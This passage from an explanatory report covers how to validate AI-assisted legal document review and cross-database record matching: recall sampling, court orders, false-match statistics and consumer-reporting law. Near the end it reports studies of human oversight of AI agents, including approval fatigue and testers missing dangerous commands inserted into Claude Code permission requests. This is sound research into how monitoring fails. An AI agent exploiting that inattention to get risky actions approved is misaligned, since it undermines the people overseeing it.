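Lawyers call the lower figure end-to-end recall. To measure it, the company would also have to sample the email that the search terms removed.

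A search can do well on average and still miss many documents of one type. Software that reads email well may fail on spreadsheets, scanned letters or chat messages, and a few hundred such documents barely affect the average. Reviewers can check for this with a stratified sample, which includes a set number of documents of each type.

A random sample of practical size is unlikely to include a single decisive document. If the discard set contains one email in which a manager admits knowing about a defect, the chance that 1,500 random documents out of 92,000 include it is 1.6%. Recall also gives that email the same weight as any other relevant document, even a duplicate newsletter. The reviewer has to look for such a document deliberately, by reading the messages of the people most involved around the dates that matter and by following up references to attachments or meetings that don't appear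 in the results.

### What courts have required

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each response to a discovery request. By signing, she certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry first, and the court can penalise her if she didn't. The rule doesn't require perfection or any particular level of recall, so the courts have had to decide what is reasonable for a computer search.

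In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the defendants had lost the privilege for 165 documents because they couldn't explain how they had searched for privileged material. They had used about seventy keywords to find the documents they were entitled to withhold, but the search missed these 165, which went to the other side. The defendants couldn't show how they had chosen the keywords, whether the people who chose them were qualified, or whether anyone had sampled the documents that the search hadn't flagged.

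Four years later, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a federal judge in New York approved a search by a classifier that learns from documents lawyers have marked, a form of technology-assisted review (TAR). According to Decover's *Case Law & Authority*, the defendant had about three million emails and proposed an initial random sample of 2,399, seven rounds of training, and a final random sample of the discarded emails. (The formula above gives 2,399 for 95% confidence and a margin of two points.) The plaintiffs objected that the method had no accepted standard of reliability. The judge pointed out that people and keyword searches also make many mistakes, and didn't claim that the method was perfect. By 2015 the same judge was calling it "black letter law" that a party may use such software if it wants to, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026).

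The most useful model for a reviewer is the Northern District of Illinois' order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), which sets out a complete test, with formulas. The test samples three groups of documents: those the review found relevant, those a person read and rejected, and those software discarded unread. The party takes 500 documents at random from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the third. A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 without being told which group a document came from or how anyone had marked it before.

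The sample includes the first group because reviewers also mark some irrelevant documents as relevant. Suppose the company in the example runs this test. The lawyer confirms that 475 of the 500 found documents are relevant, and finds 10 relevant ones among the 500 that people had rejected and 16 among the 2,000 discards.

$$\text{found} \approx 6{,}000 \times \frac{475}{500} = 5{,}700$$

$$\text{wrongly rejected} \approx 2{,}000 \times \frac{10}{500} = 40 \qquad \text{never read} \approx 92{,}000 \times \frac{16}{2{,}000} = 736$$

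$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{5{,}700}{5{,}700 + 40 + 736} \approx 88\%$$

The order describes a recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but warns against treating that figure as a pass mark. Depending on what it missed, a review can be adequate with a lower recall or inadequate with a higher one, so the other side also receives a table of all 3,000 decisions and a copy of every relevant, unprivileged document that the sample turned up for the first time, along with the recall estimate. If these documents are important and new, the search continues. A party that uses only human reviewers must run the same kind of test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected pile.

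The order's figure is calculated as if the collection were complete, so it is not end-to-end recall. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (July 2024), a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California required the parties to disclose the end-to-end figure, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. The parties had also argued about sampling, with the plaintiffs wanting 98% confidence and a margin of error of two points, which takes about 3,400 documents, and OpenAI wanting 95% and five points, which takes 384. The judge chose neither and told the parties to disclose how they had arrived at their figures.

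### Review by generative AI and by agents

In generative AI review, a lawyer writes a prompt describing what is relevant, and a language model applies it to each document. LinkedIn used Relativity's aiR for Review this way in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case. The review had no set of training examples. The model made the final decision on relevance, and people checked samples of its decisions.

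The accuracy figures published so far are encouraging but limited. In a test on 1,600 documents from one company's past case, the same product had a recall of between 80% and 90%. Results from one case can't show how well the product will perform in the next, because they depend so much on the prompt.

Tara Emory and Maura Grossman, two specialists in document review, describe an invented case in a 2026 paper that HaystackID's *Prompt Privacy* (2026) summarises. A healthcare company is accused of staffing fraud, and its lawyers start with a prompt that only repeats the other side's request. The model misses an email quietly encouraging an employee, Marcus Chen. The lawyers know from interviews that Chen had challenged the managers, and the model finds the email after they add this to the prompt. It also misses an instruction from the finance chief to improve margins, until the lawyers explain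 that such pressure can be a sign of false billing.

A model with an incomplete prompt can miss every document of a certain kind, whereas a tired human reviewer makes scattered mistakes. If the model missed hundreds of these documents, a random sample of the discard set will probably contain one or two. The person who reads the sample has to understand the theory of the case, or she will mark the finance chief's instruction as irrelevant, as the model did. Any change to the prompt creates a new discard set, which needs its own sample.

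An agent adds a further difficulty because it chooses which documents to open. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, most runs left at least one file unopened. The reviewer should therefore sample from every document in the collection that the agent did not report as relevant, including those it never opened, and not just from the documents it rejected. The calculation is then the same as for a keyword search, since it uses only the full list of documents and the list of those reported as relevant.

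Parties have begun to write tests for generative AI into their agreements, which a judge then signs. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* describes an agreement whose test uses recall, precision and a score that combines the two. HaystackID also describes an April 2026 agreement, in a group of lawsuits over hair relaxers, that keeps much of the Broiler Chicken test. The parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to the most disclosure, in July 2026, as eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports.

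| | Broiler Chicken (2018) | Hair relaxers (2026) | Cerebras (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides relevance | Classifier and people, or people alone | Language model | AI of any kind |
| Sample | 3,000 documents, read blind | At least 2,500, stratified and read blind | Discards, at 95% confidence and two points |
| Standard | Recall of about 70% to 80%, as a guide | Recall of 80%, presumed adequate | Elusion of at most 3% |
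| Prompts | None | Kept in case of later problems | Disclosed, with every change |

A search can meet the Cerebras ceiling and still miss many relevant documents. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* quotes the order as stating that the rate "shall not exceed 3%". In the company's example, a search with 68% recall would meet that limit, and so would one with 18% recall if relevant documents were rarer. The 80% recall benchmark in the hair relaxer agreement better protects the party that receives the documents. According to ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), the Cerebras parties did address the loss from running search terms first, by agreeing to compare the results with and without that step and to let the other side sample the documents the terms excluded.

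### What the other side may see

Courts usually make parties disclose their search terms, reasoning that the terms show which documents a party looked for and reveal little of what its lawyers think. The other side doesn't always have a right to change the terms, though. The judge in *Tremblay* ordered disclosure but refused to let the other side help choose them, because he expected endless arguments over wording.

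It is harder to decide whether lawyers should disclose their prompts. American law protects a lawyer's preparation for a case, known as work product, and gives the strongest protection to her opinions and strategy. Emory and Grossman argue that a refined prompt contains both. Chen's name would reveal what witnesses had told the defence, and the instruction about margins would reveal a weakness in its case. They say the other side receives the relevant documents anyway, so disclosing the prompt would add only the lawyers' reasoning. They also predict that lawyers who expect to disclose their prompts will write vague ones, which would find fewer relevant documents. Mack and Robinson (2026), in *EDRM Project and Advisory Council Leaders Author Groundbreaking Paper on GenAI Prompt*, report the exceptions. A prompt that merely repeats the request deserves little or no protection, and a court may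 allow limited questions about prompts if the documents handed over are materially deficient.

Two California rulings seem to support them. In a separate August 2024 decision in *Tremblay* and in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), courts treated lawyers' prompts as protected work product. But the *Tremblay* lawyers wrote their prompts to investigate how ChatGPT behaved, whereas a review prompt, like a search term, determines which documents the opponent will receive. This difference seems to me the best argument for disclosure. An opponent who reads the prompt might also notice that it leaves out a whole subject, an omission that a random sample can easily miss.

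Expert witnesses get less protection than lawyers from having to disclose their AI prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* (May 2026), an expert used AI to pick out documents for closer study. The magistrate judge ruled that her prompts were part of her method and that the other side could see them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). HaystackID reports that the ruling is on hold while the district judge considers an objection.

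Emory and Grossman propose that parties share validation results instead of prompts. Their paper cites the hair relaxer agreement as a model, but HaystackID notes that Grossman helped negotiate it as the court's special master, so it isn't independent evidence for their view. She also signed the Broiler Chicken order. The exchange is still reasonable, because an opponent can learn more about the result from a recall figure and the missed documents than from a prompt they can't test. But it depends on the opponent receiving them, and *Schulte* shows that this may not happen.

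The *Schulte* plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the model. In June 2026 the court refused, treating the request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side had searched, which courts allow only if there is evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs could point only to the total of 204,444 documents due for review, which alone was not evidence of one. They also objected that LinkedIn had run 25 search strings before using the AI. The court allowed this, partly because the alternative was to run the software on several terabytes of data, but said the objection might have succeeded if the plaintiffs had shown that the strings were too narrow.

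The rule is somewhat circular, because the opponent needs evidence of a deficiency to get an elusion estimate, which is itself among the best evidence of a deficiency. She can look for other specific evidence, such as a relevant email that she obtained from a third party and that the other side should have handed over, or a nickname for the product that appears throughout the documents she received but in none of the search strings.

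Judges in the same district differ on how much one side may check the other's document review. According to Berman and colleagues, two days after the *Schulte* decision, another judge in *FTC v. Uber* ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that a 2025 order in the separate litigation over assaults on Uber passengers had let Uber check the plaintiffs' lawyers by sampling their decisions about social media posts. The law isn't settled, and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (2026) notes that *Schulte* doesn't bind other courts.

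The agreement that the parties negotiated in 2023 largely decided *Schulte*. It required only that a party disclose its use of technology-assisted review, which the court took to include generative AI. ACEDS concludes that a party who wants the other side's figures should get them written into the agreement at the start. On the evidence here, that party should ask for the sample size, a blind reading by someone who knows the case, end-to-end recall with its range, and copies of the relevant documents found in the sample. If the other side is also willing to share its prompts, HaystackID advises it to first obtain an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, so that showing one prompt doesn't give up protection for everything else on the same subject.

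## Checking searches that match people across records

The main error in the searches described so far is leaving something out. An agent that looks people up in several databases can also attach a record to the wrong person, who may lose an apartment, a job or a benefit as a result.

Record matching means deciding which entries in different databases refer to the same person, company or property. A false match combines two people's records as if they belonged to one person. Court, property, company, benefit and police databases rarely share an identity number, so an agent that joins them must rely on names, birth dates and addresses.

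### From a request to a conclusion about a person

In an invented example, a city housing office helps 50,000 people with their rent and asks an agent which of them own a house. The agent can query the office's benefit file, which contains names, birth dates and home addresses, and the county property register, which lists each owner's name and the address where the county sends the tax bill. A typical error can occur at each step.

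| Step | What the agent does | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Write the queries | Asks the register for owners | Includes people who sold years ago |
| Clean the fields | Removes punctuation and suffixes | Drops "Jr.", so a father and son look identical |
| Choose a match rule | Requires the same first and last name | Matches strangers who share a name |
| Score the pairs | Adds points for each field that agrees | Counts the same evidence twice |
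| Set a threshold | Accepts every pair above 80 points | Nobody has tested what 80 points means |
| Draw a conclusion | Reports who owns a house and who doesn't | Treats a missing record as proof of no house |

Agents usually query such databases in SQL, a language for selecting and combining tables. A join lines up the rows of two tables that share a value, such as a name or a case number. If a person has several rows in each table, the join produces every combination of them. Say a tenant owns a house worth \$200,000 and a parking space worth \$10,000, and has three court judgments against her. If the agent joins her properties to her judgments and then adds up the property values, it counts each property three times:

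$$3 \times (200{,}000 + 10{,}000) = 630{,}000$$

Duplicates of this general kind have harmed tenants. National Law Review's *FTC Impose $2.25 Million Penalty Against Tenant Screening Company* describes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint about reports that listed the same criminal or eviction case more than once. A landlord could easily have read one eviction as two. The article doesn't attribute the duplicates to a join. The company had agreed to a proposed settlement, so no court had tested the allegations.

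SQL can also drop people without warning. A common type of join keeps only the rows that have a match in the other table. Blank fields can also cause rows to be dropped, because SQL treats a comparison with a blank as neither true nor false. For example, a search for properties whose status is not "sold" leaves out every property whose status is blank.

A reviewer can catch many of these errors without reading much SQL. She can ask for the number of rows and distinct people before and after each join. If 50,000 people go in and 41,000 come out, the query has dropped some. If the number of rows grows, she should find out why before anyone adds up a column. She can then work out the results for two or three people by hand, since a query that runs without error may still be wrong, as with the medical queries discussed earlier.

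The last fault in the table is the hardest to see in a finished report. A tenant who doesn't appear in the county register may own a house in the next county, through a company, or under a former name. As with a failed case-law search, the report should state only that the agent found no match in the county register on that date.

### Why a name and a birth date are weak evidence

Many people share a name. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites census figures of more than 2.4 million people called Smith and a court's estimate of over 125,000 called David Smith. Shared surnames are more common in some groups than others. Twenty-six surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. The pattern is similar for Asian and Black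 people, so matching by name will probably produce more false matches for all three groups than for non-Hispanic white people.

Adding a birth date helps less than most people expect. Take 100 people who share a first name, a last name and a year of birth. They form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday:

$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2} \times \frac{1}{365} \approx 14$$

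So about 14 pairs of different people would share a full name and full birth date.

*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) applied this reasoning to the 2012 US presidential election. In a national file of 126 million vote records, about three million pairs had the same first name, last name and birth date. Anyone who assumed each pair was one person would have counted millions of double votes. The researchers estimated how many pairs would match by chance and subtracted that number. They concluded that 97% of the votes in such pairs came from two different people, and that at most about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice.

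Birth dates can also be false. In the same file, 14% of the records had a birthday on the first of a month, when about 3% would be normal. Election officials sometimes enter such a date when they don't know the real one. Placeholder dates make two records more likely to match by chance, so Goel and colleagues left records with such dates out of their main analysis. They also left out seven states where many pairs shared a name, a birth date and an address. They suspected that many of these were fathers and sons recorded with the same birth date.

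### How a small error rate fills a list with false matches

Suppose 100 of the housing office's 50,000 tenants own a house in the county. The agent's rule finds 95 of them and wrongly matches 1% of the other 49,900 to somebody else's house.

$$0.01 \times 49{,}900 = 499 \qquad \frac{499}{95 + 499} = \frac{499}{594} \approx 84\%$$

The office would receive a list of 594 supposed owners, of whom 499 own nothing. Yet the rule was right about 99% of the tenants, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Most of the names on the list are wrong because non-owners far outnumber owners among the tenants.

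| Share of non-owners wrongly matched | False matches | All hits | Share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 499 | 594 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 145 | 34% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 5% |

The reviewer also needs to know whether an error rate is per person or per pair of records. The rates above are per person, but some software reports them per pair. If the register lists 200,000 owners, the agent has to consider 10 billion pairs, so even a false-match rate of one pair in a million would produce 10,000 false matches.

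Errors accumulate when the agent builds a profile from several databases. If it links a tenant to a property record, a company record and a court record, and each link independently has a 95% chance of being right, all three are right only 86% of the time.

### Scores and thresholds

A careful system gives each pair a score instead of a simple yes or no. Each field that agrees should raise the odds of a true match according to how much more often it agrees for true pairs than for false ones:

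$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of true pairs that agree}}{\text{share of false pairs that agree}}$$

Goel and colleagues had data that show how much one good field can add. The Interstate Crosscheck Program was a group of states that compared their voter registrations to find duplicates. Its lists for Iowa showed whether the last four digits of two registrants' Social Security numbers agreed. Among votes with the same name and birth date, 99.5% came from different people, so the odds that a pair was one person were about 1 to 199. Two different people share the last four digits only once in 10,000 times. If the digits always agree for the same person, then for a pair whose digits agree:

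$$\frac{1}{199} \times \frac{1}{1/10{,}000} \approx 50$$

The four extra digits raised the probability that both records belong to the same person from very low to about 98%, or odds of 50 to 1.

The formula can be applied field after field only if the fields are independent, and often they aren't. For example, women called Josefina are unusually likely to have been born on 19 March, the name day for Josefina, so the formula overstates the evidence for a match when two records share that name and birthday. Surname and address are also related, because families live together.

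The threshold is the lowest score at which the software accepts a pair of records as a match. Goel and colleagues cite work on voter records that accepted pairs when the probability that both records belonged to the same person was at least a threshold set between 0.75 and 0.95. In their own data, that probability was below 0.05 for a pair of votes with the same name and birth date, so no pair would have met such a threshold on those two fields alone.

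An agent's score may measure how similar two records are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A "92% match" may mean only that 92% of the letters agree, which would be true of many pairs of strangers. The reviewer should ask what share of the pairs with that score turned out to be the same person, and ignore the score if nobody knows.

### Failures of older matching systems

The following failures came from matching systems that used fixed rules chosen by people, not from AI agents. An agent that uses the same rules will make the same mistakes. An agent may also choose a different rule on each run, so good results last month would be weak evidence that today's list is accurate.

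In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports that the dealer refused because Ramirez's name was on the government's "terrorist list". TransUnion, one of the three nationwide credit bureaus, had compared people's names with this list, which comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. Ramirez's name partly matched two entries, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

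TransUnion had already lost a similar case, *Cortez v. Trans Union*. According to the CFPB, the company's own files showed that the alert concerned somebody else. The company could have prevented the false match by comparing one more field it already had. A reviewer can look for the same fault by listing the identifiers in each database and asking why the agent's rule leaves any out.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files. A jury awarded \$60 million, which an appeals court reduced to \$40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2021 because only 1,853 of the 8,185 people had suffered the concrete harm needed to sue. The Federalist Society explains that TransUnion hadn't sent the other 6,332 people's false alerts to any potential creditor during the period at issue. Lawsuits therefore undercount false matches, much as court decisions about invented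 citations undercount missed authorities.

Crosscheck could also cause problems when its matches were correct. In 2012, it flagged more than a million of some 45 million registrations by matching first name, last name and birth date. Indiana told local officials to cancel a registration if another state had a newer one with the same three details. Goel and colleagues tested what this policy would do to about 26,000 pairs of registrations in the Iowa data that each belonged to one person. Fewer than 10 of these people had voted with both registrations. In more than 2,500 pairs, the person had voted only with the older registration, which the policy would cancel. Goel and colleagues estimated that the policy would remove more than 300 registrations used for apparently legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

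Even with a perfect match rule, the policy would still have relied on a bad inference. Two registrations usually mean that a person has moved, but they are poor evidence of which registration the person still uses.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission condemned in 2023, also drew wrong conclusions even when the records belonged to the right person. The government spread each person's yearly income from tax office records evenly across the year and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. In an invented example, a student earns A\$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her A\$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she correctly reported earning nothing, so she appears to have hidden A\$13,000. A reviewer who checked only whether the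 tax record was hers would have approved the result.

### Checks before the run

The reviewer should approve the match rule along with the rest of the search plan, and the access permissions discussed earlier. A rule is specific enough to approve if it settles the following:

- which fields must agree, and whether a similar spelling counts;
- what the software does with a blank field or a placeholder date;
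- which disagreement rules out a match, such as a different middle name;
- the score at which it accepts a pair, and the range of scores that a person will review;
- how old a record may be before somebody has to fetch it again.

The nationwide credit bureaus' standard for public records is a useful minimum. After a settlement with more than thirty state attorneys general, they agreed to use a public record only if it includes a name, an address, and a Social Security number or birth date. They must also refresh it at least every 90 days. The housing office can't meet this standard because its property register contains no birth dates or Social Security numbers. It should therefore treat every hit as a lead to investigate, however high the score.

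The next step is to test the matching rule on labelled pairs, which are records that people have already confirmed as belonging to the same person or to different people. The test measures how many true matches the rule misses and how often it wrongly matches different people. It should include hard cases such as twins, fathers and sons, changed surnames and very common names, and report results for each group separately, for the same reason that document reviewers stratify their samples.

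A small test can't establish a very low false-match rate. If the office tests 300 pairs of different people and finds no false matches, the rule of three from the previous section shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. The table above shows how bad a 1% rate would be. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the office would need about 30,000 such pairs with no false matches.

Checking a random sample of the hits from a trial run takes much less work. If 84% of the hits are false, a reviewer will almost certainly notice the problem within the first ten. But this check can't find owners the rule missed, so the office still needs the labelled pairs.

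### Checks after the run

A reviewer with limited time learns most from pairs near the threshold, because accepted pairs just above it are the most likely to be false matches and rejected pairs just below it are the most likely to be misses. She can also use these pairs to test the scores. If 40 pairs have a score that is supposed to mean a 70% probability of a match, about 28 should be true matches. If she can confirm only ten, the threshold is too low. She should also check a few high-scoring pairs, since twins at the same address can score very well. How many hits a person must read depends on what the office plans to do with them.

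Before anyone acts on a match, a person should open the source record. Agents often work from copies, and companies that sell court data may supply shortened versions without a case's latest status. In the housing example, the deed would show whether the owner has a different middle name or sold the house last year.

The original record can also contain evidence that the database leaves out. Goel and colleagues retell a news report about Charles Jeter, a North Carolina politician who appeared to have voted in two states in 2004. His mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. The electronic record showed only that a vote had been cast, but someone looking at the page might have noticed the signature. According to Goel and colleagues, clerical errors in just 1.3% of records could explain every apparent double vote in their national estimate.

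Sometimes the source is wrong. National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely* describes a background check on Austin Fraase, who had applied for a job in North Dakota. An employee of the screening company searched the state courts' official website for his first name, last name and full birth date, and found one speeding conviction, which belonged to Austin's identical twin, Aaron. The court had filed the brothers together and listed Austin's name as an alias of Aaron's. Rechecking the court record would have repeated the mistake, but Austin could have explained it if asked.

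The person concerned should therefore see the match, and the records behind it, before the decision takes effect. The *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025) describes a landlord who rejected a tenant over someone else's criminal records. The landlord approved him two days after he pointed out the error, and he got the apartment because it was still available.

A right to object does little good if nobody investigates the objection. Romero (2026), in *Nationwide accused of wrongly linking driver to his father's claims*, reports a proposed class action by a driver who says he disputed the mix-up three times without getting it fixed. The FTC's complaint against the tenant screener alleges that the company told some people it had sent the landlord a correction, while telling the landlord that nothing had changed. The office should have somebody other than the agent decide each dispute and should tell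 everyone who received the wrong version. It should also correct the stored match as well as the report, because otherwise the next run may find the same false match again.

### The accuracy duty for consumer reports in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that assemble reports about people for lenders, landlords, employers and others. These companies must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" about the person in the report. The duty would not normally apply to a law firm looking up records for its own case, but it would probably apply to a company that sold tenant reports to landlords, even if an AI agent compiled them.

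The duty concerns procedures, so a false match doesn't automatically break the law. In Fraase's case, the Eighth Circuit ruled in June 2026 that the screening company could reasonably rely on an official court website and didn't have to investigate the difference in first names. Fraase had got the job without delay and had never disputed the report, but the court didn't need to decide whether he had suffered any damage.

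Courts may also accept a report most people would call out of date. Harry Smith was pardoned for his old convictions in 2020 and had them expunged in 2021, but a background report sent to a potential employer still included them. A federal judge in Virginia rejected his claim in March 2026, reasoning that an expunged conviction is still a conviction under the Act (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Background Check's Reporting Expunged Conviction Isn't Defamation or Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 2026). A reviewer who wants to know a person's current legal position therefore has to check more than the Act requires.

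A stricter rule covers public records that could keep someone from getting a job. The reporting company must either notify the person or maintain "strict procedures" to keep the information complete and up to date. *The FCRA's 'Complete and Up to Date' Standard Under § 1681k(a)(2)*, a commentary in Legal Reader, interprets this standard as requiring enough identifiers to link the record reliably to the applicant.

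The CFPB said in its 2021 opinion that matching by name alone breaches the general accuracy duty. It withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and didn't specifically criticise the name-matching opinion. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it wouldn't prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance in the meantime. Senator Raphael Warnock tried to reverse the withdrawal, but on 13 May 2026 the Senate voted against taking up his resolution (Congressional Record, 2026).

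The withdrawal didn't change the Act. Courts had found name-only matching inadequate before the CFPB wrote its opinion, and the FTC and the states also have enforcement powers. But companies may now feel less pressure. The Senate Banking Committee's *Support S.J.Res. 140 to Stop Consumers from Being Denied a Job*, a brief in favour of Warnock's resolution, says the three nationwide credit bureaus have stopped matching by name alone but some tenant and background screeners still do it. Anyone who buys a screening report, or lets an agent use one, should ask which identifiers the company matched.

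## What reviewers and checking software catch, and what it costs

All the checks described so far depend on a person noticing what is wrong, and rules that put a person "in the loop" assume that the person will. Researchers have tested this and found that reviewers miss serious errors even when no AI is involved.

Court attorneys in Los Angeles review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which let a creditor win because the debtor never responded. They have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 92 of these requests in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. The court had granted all 92, including six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a claim filed too late.

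### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. In settings such as aviation, it leads people both to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The second error matters more for legal searches, because an agent can't flag a case it never found.

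The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. A lawyer who suspects a gap in a search has to run another search, which takes much more effort than changing a label.

The strength of automation bias depends on who does the checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three gave experts a task like their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

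Worledge and colleagues ran the test closest to legal review. They built an assistant that reads the roughly 55 pages in a debt case, recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each requirement, and shows the passages it relied on. They then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, with ten minutes per case at most. A random half saw the assistant's recommendations. The correct answers were the majority view of three trained annotators.

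The table leaves out two requirements that every case met.

| Requirement | Accuracy: assistant alone | Accuracy: students alone | Accuracy: students with assistant | Defects caught: students alone | Defects caught: students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 87% | 78% | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 94% | 86% | 95% | 79% | 86% |
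| Debtor's address | 89% | 85% | 92% | 68% | 63% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 92% | 88% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| Request matches the complaint | 93% | 90% | 91% | 61% | 94% |

On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Most of the gain came from fewer false rejections. By the rates in the table, the unaided students caught about 67 of 89 defects and the aided students about 75. Six of the eight extra catches concerned one requirement. The aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some on questions that unaided students would have got right.

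The assistant was right about nine times in ten, so a student who always agreed with it would have scored well. The students also had all the evidence in one file and a list of exactly what to look for. The trial shows that reviewers can catch an AI system's mistakes under those conditions, but not that they would notice a decision missing from a search report, because the task didn't require them to look beyond the file.

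### Approving one request after another

When an agent stops for approval at every step, a person has to make the same kind of decision many times an hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In its standard setting, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file.

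Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

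Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it used the same article to announce software that replaces most of the requests. The testers also knew that the environment was artificial and the code wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

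Many users turn off permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command or used a mode that skips permission checks altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic figures showing that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

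People treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, though some may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, not because they have found an error. For a legal search, this favours asking for approval once, between the plan and the first query, and again only for the substantial changes listed earlier.

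With help, the Los Angeles students caught more than four in five defects, while Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it seems especially important that the students had come to look for defects, while the testers were trying to code and the requests interrupted them.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

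Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) is concerned with government algorithms, such as those that advise judges and police. His argument has three steps:

1. Governments allow the use of a questionable algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, so the condition gives little protection.
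3. The rule still makes the algorithm look acceptable, and when it harms somebody, the vendor and the agency can point to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Legal research has something like the third step. Vendors warn lawyers to check everything, and the lawyer is responsible for whatever she files. In *Farris*, the court penalised the lawyer and did not require any change to the software. A court has good reason to hold a lawyer responsible for what she signs, but a vendor that can rely on this has less reason to make its search logs easy to check.

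Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply to Green is that his second step is too general. The survey of automation bias found that experts on familiar tasks do considerably better than online workers, and the Los Angeles students improved with the assistant's help. But this reply partly supports his point, because Worledge and colleagues tested reviewers before the court adopted the tool, which is close to what Green asks for. An office that buys a research agent and tells its staff to "review the output" has no such evidence.

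Oversight can also be justified on grounds other than accuracy. A tenant who loses her benefit because of a false match needs somebody to complain to, and a court needs somebody to question about a false citation. A reviewer can serve both purposes even if she catches few errors, but calling her a safeguard against errors would then be misleading.

Green's criticism is most convincing where reviewers are short of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comment that the people who review banned Gmail accounts have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. The Los Angeles attorneys, with four minutes per case, were in the same position before they had any AI.

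### What citation-checking software catches

One reason to give software the repetitive part of the review is that it doesn't get tired. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI systems find bad citations in *Who Checks the Citations?*. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short passages. A thousand come from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT, and the researchers put errors into half of these. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, and the researchers checked these statements by hand. About a quarter of the 4,499 citations in the benchmark contain an error.

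| Error | How the researchers made it | Share that the GPT-5 agent found |
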